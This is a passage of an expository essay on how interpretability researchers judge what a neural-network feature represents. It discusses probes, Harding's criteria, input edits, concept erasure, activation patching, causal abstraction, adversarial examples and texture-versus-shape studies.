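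The new texts do not seem to be the cause of these failures. People compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that had activated it, and rated 79 per cent of the 62 indistinguishable. Real activating texts got that rating 83 per cent of the time. One known cause of such misses is that a feature for mathematics may stay inactive when a more specific feature for algebra is active. This method has the advantage of needing no description of the feature, but because the new texts imitate old ones, it tests reliability under familiar conditions, not shifted ones.

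A change of data can alter what a feature seems to mean. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model. In a collection of Quora questions, these sentences were about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with dates, and in novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. The neurons in the study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections, though the network was the same each time.

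Probes have the same weakness, since a probe's score depends on the data used to fit and test it (Belinkov, *Probing Classifiers*, 2021). *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes for visual concepts often had high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious cues. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), the score of one kind of probe for language models fell from 0.58 to 0.27 on unfamiliar data.

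Correlations in the test data can also make a model seem to use a cue that it ignores. In an experiment in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), property A always went with the label, while property B appeared in 80 per cent of the positive test images and 20 per cent of the negative ones. If half the images are positive, a feature that responds only to A will be active on 80 per cent of the images that contain B. An evaluator who looked only at B might think that the feature detects it. She can avoid this mistake by comparing images that contain both A and B with images that contain only A.

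### How the choice of photographs changes the scores

Suppose F is active on every horse, on no cow by day and, with the higher threshold, on 40 per cent of cows at night. The table gives the overlap score for two descriptions on four possible test sets.

| Test photographs | "Horse" | "Horse or cow at night" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 horses, 500 cows by day | 100% | 100% |
| 500 horses, 490 cows by day, 10 cows at night | 99% | 99% |
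| 500 horses, 500 cows at night | 71% | 70% |
| 500 horses, 1,000 cows at night | 56% | 60% |

In the top row, F is always right when active and always active when it should be, under either description. Adding ten photos of cows at night barely changes this. With 500, "horse" fits slightly better, and with 1,000, "horse or cow at night" does. F is the same in every row, so the evaluator could make either description fit better by choosing how many cows to photograph at night.

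Reporting each group separately, as with Waterbirds, solves part of this problem, because F is active on 40 per cent of cows at night however many such cows there are. But if the evaluator has no photographs taken at night, she can't report that group, and her perfect scores on the others don't show that anything is missing.

### Approaching ideal conditions by elimination

The evaluator starts with rival descriptions of F and tries to eliminate them, rather than starting with a description of C. If F stays inactive on watermarked boats and empty meadows, she can drop "watermark" and "meadow". If it also stays inactive on cows at night, she can drop "horse or cow at night". She keeps "horse" as long as it correctly predicts F's activity wherever its predictions differ from a rival's.

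She may also find that "horse" predicts F well only above a certain brightness. That limit resembles an entry in C, but she has measured it instead of stipulating it, and she keeps the cows at night in her results as failures. The procedure isn't circular in the way that excluding long-necked cows was, because she doesn't exclude any case on the basis of how F responded to it.

On this view, shift tests approximate ideal conditions by varying the other things F responds to, which separates its response to horses from its responses to those things. Nobody has to say in advance which conditions would remove them all. The view is only that "horse" predicts F better than the rivals tested, under the conditions tried, not that "horse" must be F's content. This weaker claim would be enough for the farmer, who needs to know how often the alarm will go off for cows at night, if the tests included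 cows at night.

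## The view that one concept must be changed at a time

When accuracy drops at a new hospital, an evaluator can't tell from the drop alone which difference between the hospitals caused it. Testing at more hospitals helps only if those differences don't always occur together. On the causal view, she learns more by changing one thing herself and keeping the rest fixed. She can change one property of a photograph and see whether feature F's activity changes, or change F's activity and see whether the network's output changes.

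Suppose F is more active on watermarked photographs of boats than on unwatermarked ones. The watermark may be the cause, or the photographer who uses it may also own a better camera, and F may respond to sharpness. If the evaluator adds the watermark to a photograph that lacked it and F becomes active, she can rule out the camera, because both versions came from the same camera.

Changing F itself instead tests whether the network uses F. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* points out that a system can carry a lot of information about something without having any state that represents it.

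### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a network's activity represents a property when the network performs a task:

1. Information: the activity carries information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

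Many philosophers of cognitive science accept some version of these criteria. Harding adds a test for each one that researchers can run with probes, and treats the result as a matter of degree.

The information criterion is the easiest to test. Let Z be the property and *h* the activity. The information that *h* carries about Z is

> I(Z; *h*) = H(Z) − H(Z | *h*),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows *h*. If half the photographs show horses, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activity carries at least 0.8 bits of information about horses.

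If a probe can decode information from a network, that doesn't show that the network uses the information. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine that Othello-GPT represents only the list of moves. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the board from that list, even though the model had never represented the board.

Harding proposes testing for use by reducing the information about Z in the activity, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activity, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The researcher fits several probes that the later layers could plausibly resemble, and the change must make every probe's predictions of Z less certain.

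Leaving the model's other information unchanged is harder. Harding's example is the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", for which the language model BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If a researcher removes BERT's information about which nouns are singular and BERT stops favoring "waves", it may have been using that information, or the change may also have scrambled its information about the sentence's grammatical structure, including which noun goes with the verb. Harding therefore adds a control condition, which requires probes for other properties to give roughly the same answers before and after the change.

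The third test corrects the activity instead of reducing the information in it. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the activity represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activity until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again without disturbing other properties. If BERT now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activity had misrepresented the word.

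An evaluator could run this test on the 100 cows at night, using the label "cow" as the standard for a good output. Assume that raising F's activity raises the "horse" score.

| What F might represent | The 70 cows on which F is active | The 30 cows on which F is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | F should be inactive; lowering it improves the output | Nothing to correct |
| Horse or cow at night | Nothing to correct | F should be active; raising it makes the output worse |

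Under Harding's definition, an activation is a misrepresentation only if correcting it improves the output. So F misrepresents the 70 cows if the property is "horse", but misrepresents nothing if the property is "horse or cow at night". The third criterion requires that error be possible, so it favours "horse". But if the labellers had counted cows at night as horses, the same test on the same network would have favoured "horse or cow at night".

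The control condition prevents a grass detector from passing the test for horses. Without that condition, the detector might seem to pass if most horses stand in meadows, because it carries information about horses, the network uses it, and lowering its activity on an empty meadow improves the output. To meet the control condition, the evaluator would have to change the feature's information about horses without changing its information about grass, and she can't, because both probes read the same direction. Harding accepts that when two properties are correlated in the training data, there may be no fact about which of them the activity represents. The evaluator can sometimes separate the two by refitting the probes on photographs of horses on sand and of empty meadows. A horse probe that reads only a grass detector would then fail, so the feature wouldn't even meet the information criterion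 for horses.

### The dispute over the third criterion

In Dretske's account and in *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), information can't be false. If that is right, criteria that include only information and use would leave out what distinguishes a representation from a reliable sign, which is that a representation can be false.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts criteria close to Harding's first two but rejects the third. Harding includes the third on the grounds that correct representation should help explain a system's successes, and misrepresentation its failures. Yetman replies that neither explains anything by itself. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost every time, while a driver whose map shows only the highways correctly will do well by staying on them. Yetman adds that knowledge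 is a kind of representation that can't be false.

The two map examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together, which weakens Harding's reason for the criterion. But they don't show that something could be a map if it couldn't be wrong about a street. The argument from knowledge is also weak, because people call a state knowledge only when it is true, and the same brain state could presumably have been a false belief in other circumstances. Yetman doesn't deny that representations can be wrong. The disagreement is over whether a researcher has to show that something can be wrong before calling it a representation.

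An evaluator of a classifier has reason to keep the criterion, since without it she would have trouble choosing between descriptions of F. For example, "horse" and "horse or cow at night" may both meet the conditions on information and use. Yetman's second complaint, that Harding ties what a system represents to one task, is more damaging. A map of Toronto should help to explain trips between any two points in the city. The table above has the same weakness as Harding's account, because changing the labels would change its result without changing F.

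### Editing the input

A minimal edit changes a property of an input and as little else as possible. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" in "The acting was superb" reverses the opinion but keeps the subject, the length and most of the style. In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed that people who build tests for language models write several small edits of each test item, usually ones that change the correct answer. They called each such group a contrast set. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every item right, so a model that judges a film review by the director's name will fail when the edits reverse the opinion but keep the name.

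CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews from 2022, uses such edits to measure how much each concept affects a model's output. Writers took real reviews and changed the opinion of one aspect (the food, the service, the ambience or the noise) while trying to keep everything else. Other people then labelled the opinion of each aspect and gave the review an overall rating. If *x* is the original review, *x′* is the edited one and *f* is the model's output, the effect of the change for that pair is

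> *f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*).

Averaging over many pairs gives the concept's typical effect. Suppose a model predicts the following star ratings for four versions of a review:

| Food | Service | Predicted stars |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 4.1 |
| Bad | Good | 2.9 |
| Good | Bad | 3.1 |
| Bad | Bad | 1.9 |

Changing only the food lowers the prediction by 1.2 stars, and changing only the service lowers it by 1.0. A researcher who has only unedited reviews, in which good food always comes with good service, would see only the top and bottom rows. The researcher would find a difference of 2.2 stars between reviews that praise the food and reviews that criticise it, but couldn't tell how much of that difference is due to the food, even with more reviews of the same kind. An evaluator can do the same subtraction with F's activity in place of the star rating.

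An edit may also change something it was meant to leave alone. If a writer changes "hot soup" to "cold soup", readers may conclude that the waiter was slow. In CEBaB, people labelled every aspect of the edited reviews, so a researcher can leave out the pairs in which the opinion of the service also changed. That doesn't help with properties that nobody labelled, such as length, which may change because writers use more words when they complain.

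The same problem arises with photographs. Suppose the evaluator darkens a daytime photograph of a cow and F becomes active. The darkness may be responsible, but darkening the photograph also hid the markings on the cow's coat. She could separate the two by editing the original photograph to make the coat plain brown. If F becomes active on that version, missing markings are enough to activate it without darkness.

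The editor also has to think of a concept before she can change it. If she edits only horses, meadows and watermarks, she won't discover that a network uses traces left by a particular camera. An adversarial search can find patterns she would never have thought of, but they may be hard to describe. Harding suggests getting candidate explanations from experts on the subject or from a language model. This should produce a longer list, though the right concept may still be missing.

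Repeated trials matter as well as edits, even when testing the best current models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

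The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their scores fell to an average of 85.8 per cent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4. Yet they could succeed on every family if allowed several tries, so they seldom lacked the ability altogether. These questions are harder for models than easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries.

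The variants are not minimal edits of a single concept, so a failure on one of them doesn't show which cue caused it. But the results matter for comparisons between an original and an edited version. Suppose a model is right 97 per cent of the time on both versions of a question, so the edit doesn't affect its accuracy. If a researcher asks each version once, there is a 5.8 per cent chance that one answer is right and the other wrong. The researcher would need to ask each version many times before attributing a difference to the edit. An image classifier with fixed weights doesn't have this problem, because the same photograph always produces the same activity in F.

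### Erasing a direction

Researchers can also change a network's activity without touching the input. The simplest way is to erase information. Iterative null-space projection, a method that Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, has four steps:

1. Fit a linear probe that detects the property from the activity.
2. Remove the part of the activity that lies along the probe's direction.
3. Fit a new linear probe to what remains, and remove its direction too.
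4. Continue until no linear probe can detect the property.

Elazar and colleagues used erasure to test whether language models rely on properties such as part of speech, an approach they called amnesic probing. If a model predicts words less well after they erase a property, that is evidence that it was using the property. Because any erasure may do some harm, they also removed the same number of directions at random and compared the damage. They found that how easily a probe can detect a property is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it.

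Erasing one concept can damage another. Suppose the activity at some layer is two numbers, (3, 4), and a horse probe has the direction (1, 0). Erasing that direction leaves (0, 4). If a grass probe has the direction (0.6, 0.8), its score falls from 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0 to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The evaluator meant to remove only the horse concept but has also removed over a third of the grass score. If the network's output gets worse, she can't tell whether the 'horse' loss or the 'grass' loss caused it.

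Harding argues that nothing in the method prevents this. Only directions at right angles to each other are safe, and a layer with *d* numbers has at most *d* such directions, so if there are more properties than numbers, some must overlap. Harding also points out that the test for use only requires the probes to become less certain about the property, whereas the method makes them completely uncertain. A smaller change might reveal the same dependence with less damage to other concepts.

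The method can also remove too little. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a non-linear probe could still detect the property even after they had erased it well enough that linear probes could not. If the network's later layers process the activity non-linearly, they may still use the property, and the output may not change. An unchanged output after erasure is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the property.

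### Swapping activity between inputs

Instead of erasing F's activity, the evaluator can replace it with F's activity on a different photograph. Researchers call this an interchange intervention or activation patching. Suppose a network assigns the label "horse" a probability of 0.95 for a photograph of a horse and 0.10 for a photograph of a cow. The evaluator runs the cow photograph through the network again, but sets F to the value it had for the horse. If the probability rises to 0.80, F accounts for most of the difference in probability between the two photographs. If it rises only to 0.12, the network must be relying mainly on other features.

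Swapping in a value from another photograph partly answers the objection that edited activity may never occur naturally. A researcher who doubles a feature's activity may push it to a value that no photograph produces, and the network's response may reveal little about how it normally works. A swapped value has occurred on at least one real photograph, but the combination may be new, since the network has a horse's value for F alongside a cow's values for everything else.

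Harding discusses two further ways that changing the activity can mislead. Other parts of the network may compensate, so that a feature the network normally uses seems unimportant, or a small disturbance may grow as it passes through many layers. One remedy is to look at the effect after each layer, not only at the final output. Another is to compare the change with random changes of the same size, as Elazar and colleagues did for erasure.

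Swapping works best when two inputs differ in only one property, which usually limits it to simple cases such as replacing "he" with "she". Harding also thinks it has a deeper problem, which is that the evaluator has to assume the network represents the second input correctly. If she takes F's value from an input showing another cow at night, she may be replacing one error with another. Choosing an input on which the network gives the right answer makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

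Even a good swap only shows her what would have happened if F had been in the state that some other photograph produces. To find out whether F misrepresented this cow, she wants to know what would have happened if F had represented it correctly. The two outcomes may differ, because the correct activity for a cow at night could be different from the activity for a cow by day.

### Causal abstraction

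So far the evaluator has tested one feature at a time. Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about how several parts of a network work together. The researcher writes down a simpler model, matches its variables with parts of the network, and checks whether changing a part of the network has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task from psychology. A child or a network sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the relation between the shapes is the same as the relation between the faces. The correct answer is "yes" if the shapes match and the faces match, or if the shapes differ and the faces differ. Otherwise, it is "no".

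A simple model of the task has two intermediate variables. B1 is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they don't, and B2 is defined the same way for the faces. The answer is "yes" if B1 equals B2. To test this model, a researcher could give the network two matching shapes and two different faces, for which the answer is "no". The researcher would then replace the activity that supposedly corresponds to B2 with the activity from an input where the faces match. The model predicts that the answer will change to "yes". If the network behaves as predicted for every such swap, the model is a causal abstraction of it.

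The correspondence is easy to see in a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand. One of its internal numbers is the first face's value minus the second's, and another is the second's minus the first's, with negative results set to zero. The two numbers are equal only when the faces match, so together they correspond to B2. In a network trained on this task, earlier work by Geiger and others had found no group of neurons that corresponded to B1 or B2, but the correspondence appeared once they looked at directions instead of individual neurons.

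### An imperfect match as misrepresentation

Networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, and Geiger and colleagues use the mismatches to explain error. Suppose two different faces put the network into the state it is normally in when faces match, so it gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues think it natural to say that the network has misrepresented the faces as the same.

This lets the evaluator describe errors inside a network without defining ideal conditions. If "horse" is a variable in a simple model that matches F's causal role almost everywhere, then that model serves as the standard of correctness, and F's responses to cows at night are errors because they depart from it.

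But some more complicated model always fits better. Geiger and colleagues describe one with a variable just like B2 except that it also counts the troublesome pair of faces as a match. This model fits the network perfectly, so by its standard the network has made no error. This is the disjunction problem again, with "the faces match, or they are this particular pair" in place of "horse or cow at night". Strictly speaking, their own theory implies that the network implements the complicated model and not the simple one.

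They offer two reasons for preferring the simple model anyway. The first, taken from Buckner, is that a larger system may treat the network's response as an error and tend to correct it. As before, this reason is weaker for a classifier whose weights are frozen.

The second reason is that simpler models may predict new cases better. This also applies to frozen networks, and an evaluator can test it. If the exception is a single odd pair of faces, the simple model will be right about nearly all new pairs. If the pair went wrong because both faces were in shadow, other pairs in shadow will probably go wrong too, and a model with the variable "the faces match, or both are in shadow" would predict better than the simple one. Simplicity is therefore a good reason to start with "horse", but a pattern in F's errors would count against it.

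### Whether a flexible mapping can fit any algorithm

Matching a model to a network is too easy if the researcher can match the model's variables to any function of the network's activity, however complicated. Geiger and colleagues report a theorem to this effect by Sutter and colleagues (2025). Roughly, if a network solves a task, is large enough, and loses almost no information from one layer to the next, then any algorithm that solves the same task is a causal abstraction of the network under some mapping.

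Suppose one algorithm identifies horses by checking for a mane and then for hooves, and another compares the animal's outline with its texture. If both always give the same answers as the network, the theorem implies that either would fit the network under a suitable mapping. Passing a causal test would then not show which algorithm the network uses, even if intervening on its activity produced exactly the results the evaluator's hypothesis predicted.

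The danger is smaller in practice, because the mappings that the theorem guarantees are extremely complicated. Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding them in experiments, even with neural networks trained to search for them. The usual precaution is to allow only linear mappings, which amounts to looking for directions. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had turned out to need a non-linear mapping. However, small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do store information non-linearly, so allowing only linear mappings would miss some real structure.

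Geiger and colleagues, more surprisingly, accept the theorem. They grant that a network implements every algorithm that fits it under some mapping, because a researcher can use each mapping to control the network. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with untried inputs, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to do that.

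This reply has some experimental support. Huang and colleagues (2025), whose work Geiger and colleagues discuss, used only linear mappings to locate causal variables in language models. In one kind of task, the model decides whether a price lies between two numbers, and its answer shouldn't depend on whether the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Locating the variables helped predict whether a model would still be right on variants of a task, including some on which other prediction methods did badly.

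An evaluator could use the same check on the horse feature. She would find the mapping using only daytime photographs, hold it fixed, and then test whether swapping F's activity between night photographs still changes the label as her model predicts.

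## Does failure under shift show an error or a different concept?

Suppose again that feature F is active on every horse, on no cow by day, and on 70 of 100 cows at night. The views share this description of F's activity but differ on whether the 70 activations on cows are mistakes about horses or correct applications of a broader concept.

| View | The 70 activations are errors if | F has a broader concept if |
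|---|---|---|
| Ideal conditions fix content | F ignores cows in clear photographs | F also responds to cows in clear photographs |
| Training fixes content | Training would have corrected them | Training gave no reason to correct them |
| Shift tests are enough | "Horse" still predicts F's activity better than its rivals do | A rival predicts it better |
| Causal tests are needed | Correcting F's activity improves the output | Correcting it makes the output no better |
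| The evaluator's standard decides | She wanted F to detect only horses | She wanted F to detect cows at night too |

Boghossian would doubt that anyone could know the clear photographs were the right ones to use. The views can also disagree about whether the same activation is an error. Suppose F detects only the watermark on the training photographs of horses, and is active on a watermarked photograph of a boat. An evaluator who counts clear photographs of boats with the watermark as ideal will conclude that F represents watermarks and that the activation is correct. Someone who thinks F represents whatever its activity helped the network to label will conclude that F represents horses and that the activation is an error.

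### The evaluator's own standard

The last row of the table extends Petersen's point about the raccoon labelled as a cat. The label is an error because people wanted only cats to be labelled that way, and nothing inside the network has to make it an error. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Petersen also compares such errors with a false sentence in Wikipedia, which misrepresents the world only through the people who read it.

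Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, give some support to this view. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000, and a search shows that the model would have approved it at £45,000. People call this an explanation. When the same kind of search finds a tiny change to a photograph's pixels that alters its label, people call the result an adversarial example. Both searches solve the same mathematical problem of finding the input closest to the original that gets a different label. Browne and Swift argue that people treat the results differently because they understand what an income is, whereas the brightness of a pixel means little to them. Making the change simpler doesn't help, because changing one visible pixel is often enough to alter a label but still doesn't explain it.

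The evaluator's standard is the right one for judging the farmer's alarm, since the farmer bought it for a purpose. The standard works less well as an account of what F represents. If the farmer sells the camera to a neighbour who wants to know about any large animal in the field at night, the 70 activations stop being errors although nothing in the network has changed. An evaluator who says that F represents horses usually hopes to predict how it will respond to a donkey, and she can't predict that from what she wanted F to do. Petersen also considers this answer incomplete, because philosophers were trying to explain how a system could be wrong by its own standard.

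### Training on photographs that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a network is often responding to real patterns when an adversarial example seems to make it err. For example, a network may label a photograph of a dog as a cat after an imperceptible change. Ordinary photographs contain patterns that reliably go with the label, but people don't notice them and a small change to the pixels can reverse them. The paper calls these patterns non-robust features, though "non-robust cues" is a clearer name because they are properties of the photographs, not of the network.

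Let *y* be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let *f*(*x*) be the strength of a cue in photograph *x*. The cue is useful if *y·f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to each photograph. Suppose a cue averages 0.3 on cats and −0.3 on dogs, so *y·f*(*x*) averages 0.3. If small changes can shift the cue by 0.5, the adversary can lower the average to −0.2, and the cue then points to the wrong animal on average. A cue that started at 0.9 would still average 0.4 after the same attack.

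To find out whether non-robust cues are useful on their own, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets from them:

1. They took an ordinary training photograph, such as one of a dog, and chose a new label for it, such as "cat".
2. They changed the pixels slightly so that a normally trained network would classify the photograph as a cat.
3. They stored the result with the label "cat". To a person, it looked like a mislabelled dog.
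4. They trained a new network only on photographs made in this way.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

In one version, they chose the new labels at random. In the other, the original class determined the new label, so every dog might be relabelled "cat". They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of things, and a reduced version of ImageNet, a large and widely used collection of labelled photographs.

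| Training photographs | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed, with new labels fixed by class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The bottom row is the most surprising, because the visible cues in that training set pointed to the wrong answers. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will label ordinary dogs as cats. The new networks must have learned mainly from the changes people couldn't see.

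The middle row is weaker evidence, because changing a dog photograph to fool a network may also add faint traces of a cat's visible properties. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy with random labels. They are much less likely to explain the bottom row, where the dog's appearance is far stronger than any trace of a cat and would lead a network to the wrong label.

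So at least some adversarial failures are responses to informative patterns rather than meaningless noise. The pattern that makes the network label the dog a cat also correlates with cats in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a human phenomenon, because people decide which changes are too small to matter. This fits the view that a response counts as an error because of the evaluator's standard.

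But the network may still have made a mistake. Someone who recognises leopards by their spots is using a cue that does correlate with leopards, but they are still wrong if they take a spotted sofa for a leopard. Every detector relies on some cue, so finding a genuine cue behind a response doesn't show that the feature represents the cue rather than the animal. The experiment rules out one explanation of the failure, that the network responded to nothing in particular, but it doesn't help solve the disjunction problem.

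In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) accepts that networks probably learn some concepts that people don't use. For example, a certain texture may be typical of sweaters, although people recognise sweaters in other ways. But Freiesleben thinks networks often give such cues too much importance. Even if a panda's fur has a texture typical of gibbons, the panda's shape should outweigh it. On this account, the network may detect the texture correctly but make a mistake when combining it with other evidence.

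### Bugs, artefacts and stand-ins for concepts

Some adversarial examples don't rely on a useful cue. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that fool one network but not others, and that a new network trained on them can't learn to classify ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs. An evaluator can therefore use the relabelling experiment to sort adversarial failures. If a new network trained on the altered photographs does well on ordinary ones, the alterations contained a useful cue. If it learns nothing, the evaluator has no evidence of an unfamiliar concept, and calling the failures errors is more reasonable.

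A cue can be useful without being a property of the animals. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, suggests that some of these cues are artefacts, like lens flares. A flare is a streak or spot that a camera's lens adds when bright light hits it. The flare is good evidence that the sun is near the edge of the picture, but nothing in the scene has that shape. Buckner's other example is the Gibbs phenomenon, the ripples that appear beside a sharp edge when a calculation builds the edge out of smooth waves. The ripples reliably mark the edge, but they are not in the original.

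Buckner connects this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle" of induction. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", meaning green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions, yet people expect later emeralds to be green. A common answer is that only "green" picks out a real similarity. Networks complicate this answer if they can predict well from properties that seem as strange to people as grue. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of artefacts to tell which of these properties are real.

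We can't settle this from the accuracies that Ilyas and colleagues report, because artefacts also help with prediction. An evaluator could photograph the same animals with a different camera, or compare networks of different designs. A cue that disappears when the camera changes is probably an artefact of the camera. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the relabelled photographs, and the designs that learned the most were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for another network. This suggests that different designs pick up some of the same cues, although an artefact common to all such networks would produce the same result.

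Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, likewise allows that an adversarial example may involve a failure to represent anything, content that people can't understand, or an artefact. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, proposes instead that networks have "functional concept proxies", which function as concepts in some tasks but not others. F might stand in for a concept of horses by day but not at night.

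According to Boge, failures can reveal that a network had only a proxy, especially if they show that it lacks the connections a concept would normally have. For example, a network might label dogs correctly without having connected dogs to legs, fur and ears. Confusing cows with horses in the dark would not be enough evidence, since people do that too. This idea gives an evaluator a reason to say which tasks F can be trusted with, but it doesn't settle whether the 70 activations are errors. The standard for having a proxy is also low. Boge thinks even an automatic door presumably has one for "person", because its designers built it that way.

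### Texture and shape

The same uncertainty affects a long-running dispute about whether image networks recognise objects by texture or by shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which the shape and the texture belong to different categories, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used style transfer to combine 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures, which gave 1,280 test images in 16 categories. They then counted how often people and networks chose the category of the shape or the texture, leaving out answers that matched neither.

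People chose the shape in 95.9 per cent of these answers. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, gave the shape label in 22.1 per cent and the texture label in 77.9 per cent. Three other networks also gave the texture label more often, with shape scores between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, its shape score rose to 81 per cent. The bias towards texture therefore came at least partly from the training photographs and not from the network's design.

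Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, doubt that the test can show that ResNet-50's "elephant" means "elephant texture". The texture images also contained colours and parts of outlines. The textures covered the background as well as the object, so they took up more of the picture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) had already found that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose steadily as the background changed from plain white to the original texture.

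Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much of its accuracy a network kept. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting each photograph into a coarse grid and shuffling the pieces. A finer grid also disrupted local shape, the shape of an object's parts. A smoothing filter removed much of the texture but kept most edges.

| Share of original accuracy kept | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed |
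|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |

On this test, ResNet-50 depends most on local shape. The two results don't contradict each other, because one test measures which cue determines the answer when cues disagree, and the other measures how much worse a network performs without a cue. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each category and picks the highest total. A cat's shape contributes 3 points to "cat", and its fur contributes 4. If an evaluator removes the fur's texture, "cat" still wins with 3 points, and if she removes the shape, it wins with 4. But a cat with an elephant's skin gets 3 points for "cat" and 4 for "elephant", so the network answers "elephant". Its answer matches the texture in every conflict of this kind, yet it can still recognise a cat from its shape alone.

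The scoring of a conflict test also matters. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same shape score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. When they let standard networks choose from all their usual labels on the original conflict images, the networks named the shape 4 per cent of the time and the texture 21 per cent. Most answers matched neither, so the preference for texture describes a minority of the responses.

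Suppression has a similar weakness, because shuffling a picture may simply do more damage than smoothing it. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They used a fixed set of image measurements, independent of the networks under test, to calculate how far apart the categories were compared with the spread within each category. If *J* is this ratio, the damage done by an alteration is

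> 1 − *J*(altered) / *J*(original).

If the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. At similar levels of damage, all five networks of the type Burgert and colleagues had mainly studied lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting shapes. This suggests they relied more on texture after all.

However, Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffling with a smooth distortion of the picture. At the one setting for which they list results before any matching, four of the five networks already lost more from blurring than from the distortion. The new way of disrupting shape may therefore explain part of the reversal. Their image-based measure of damage could also miss information that a network uses. The claim that "ResNet-50 relies on texture" is incomplete unless it specifies how the images were altered and how the damage was measured, and it doesn't show that the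 network's concept of a cat is a concept of fur.

### When the wanted feature is present but outweighed

Both kinds of test measure only the network's final answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, examined the features behind that answer. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent when the test images also included birds on the other background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94 per cent. It had learned to tell the birds apart almost as well as a network that had never seen a misleading background.

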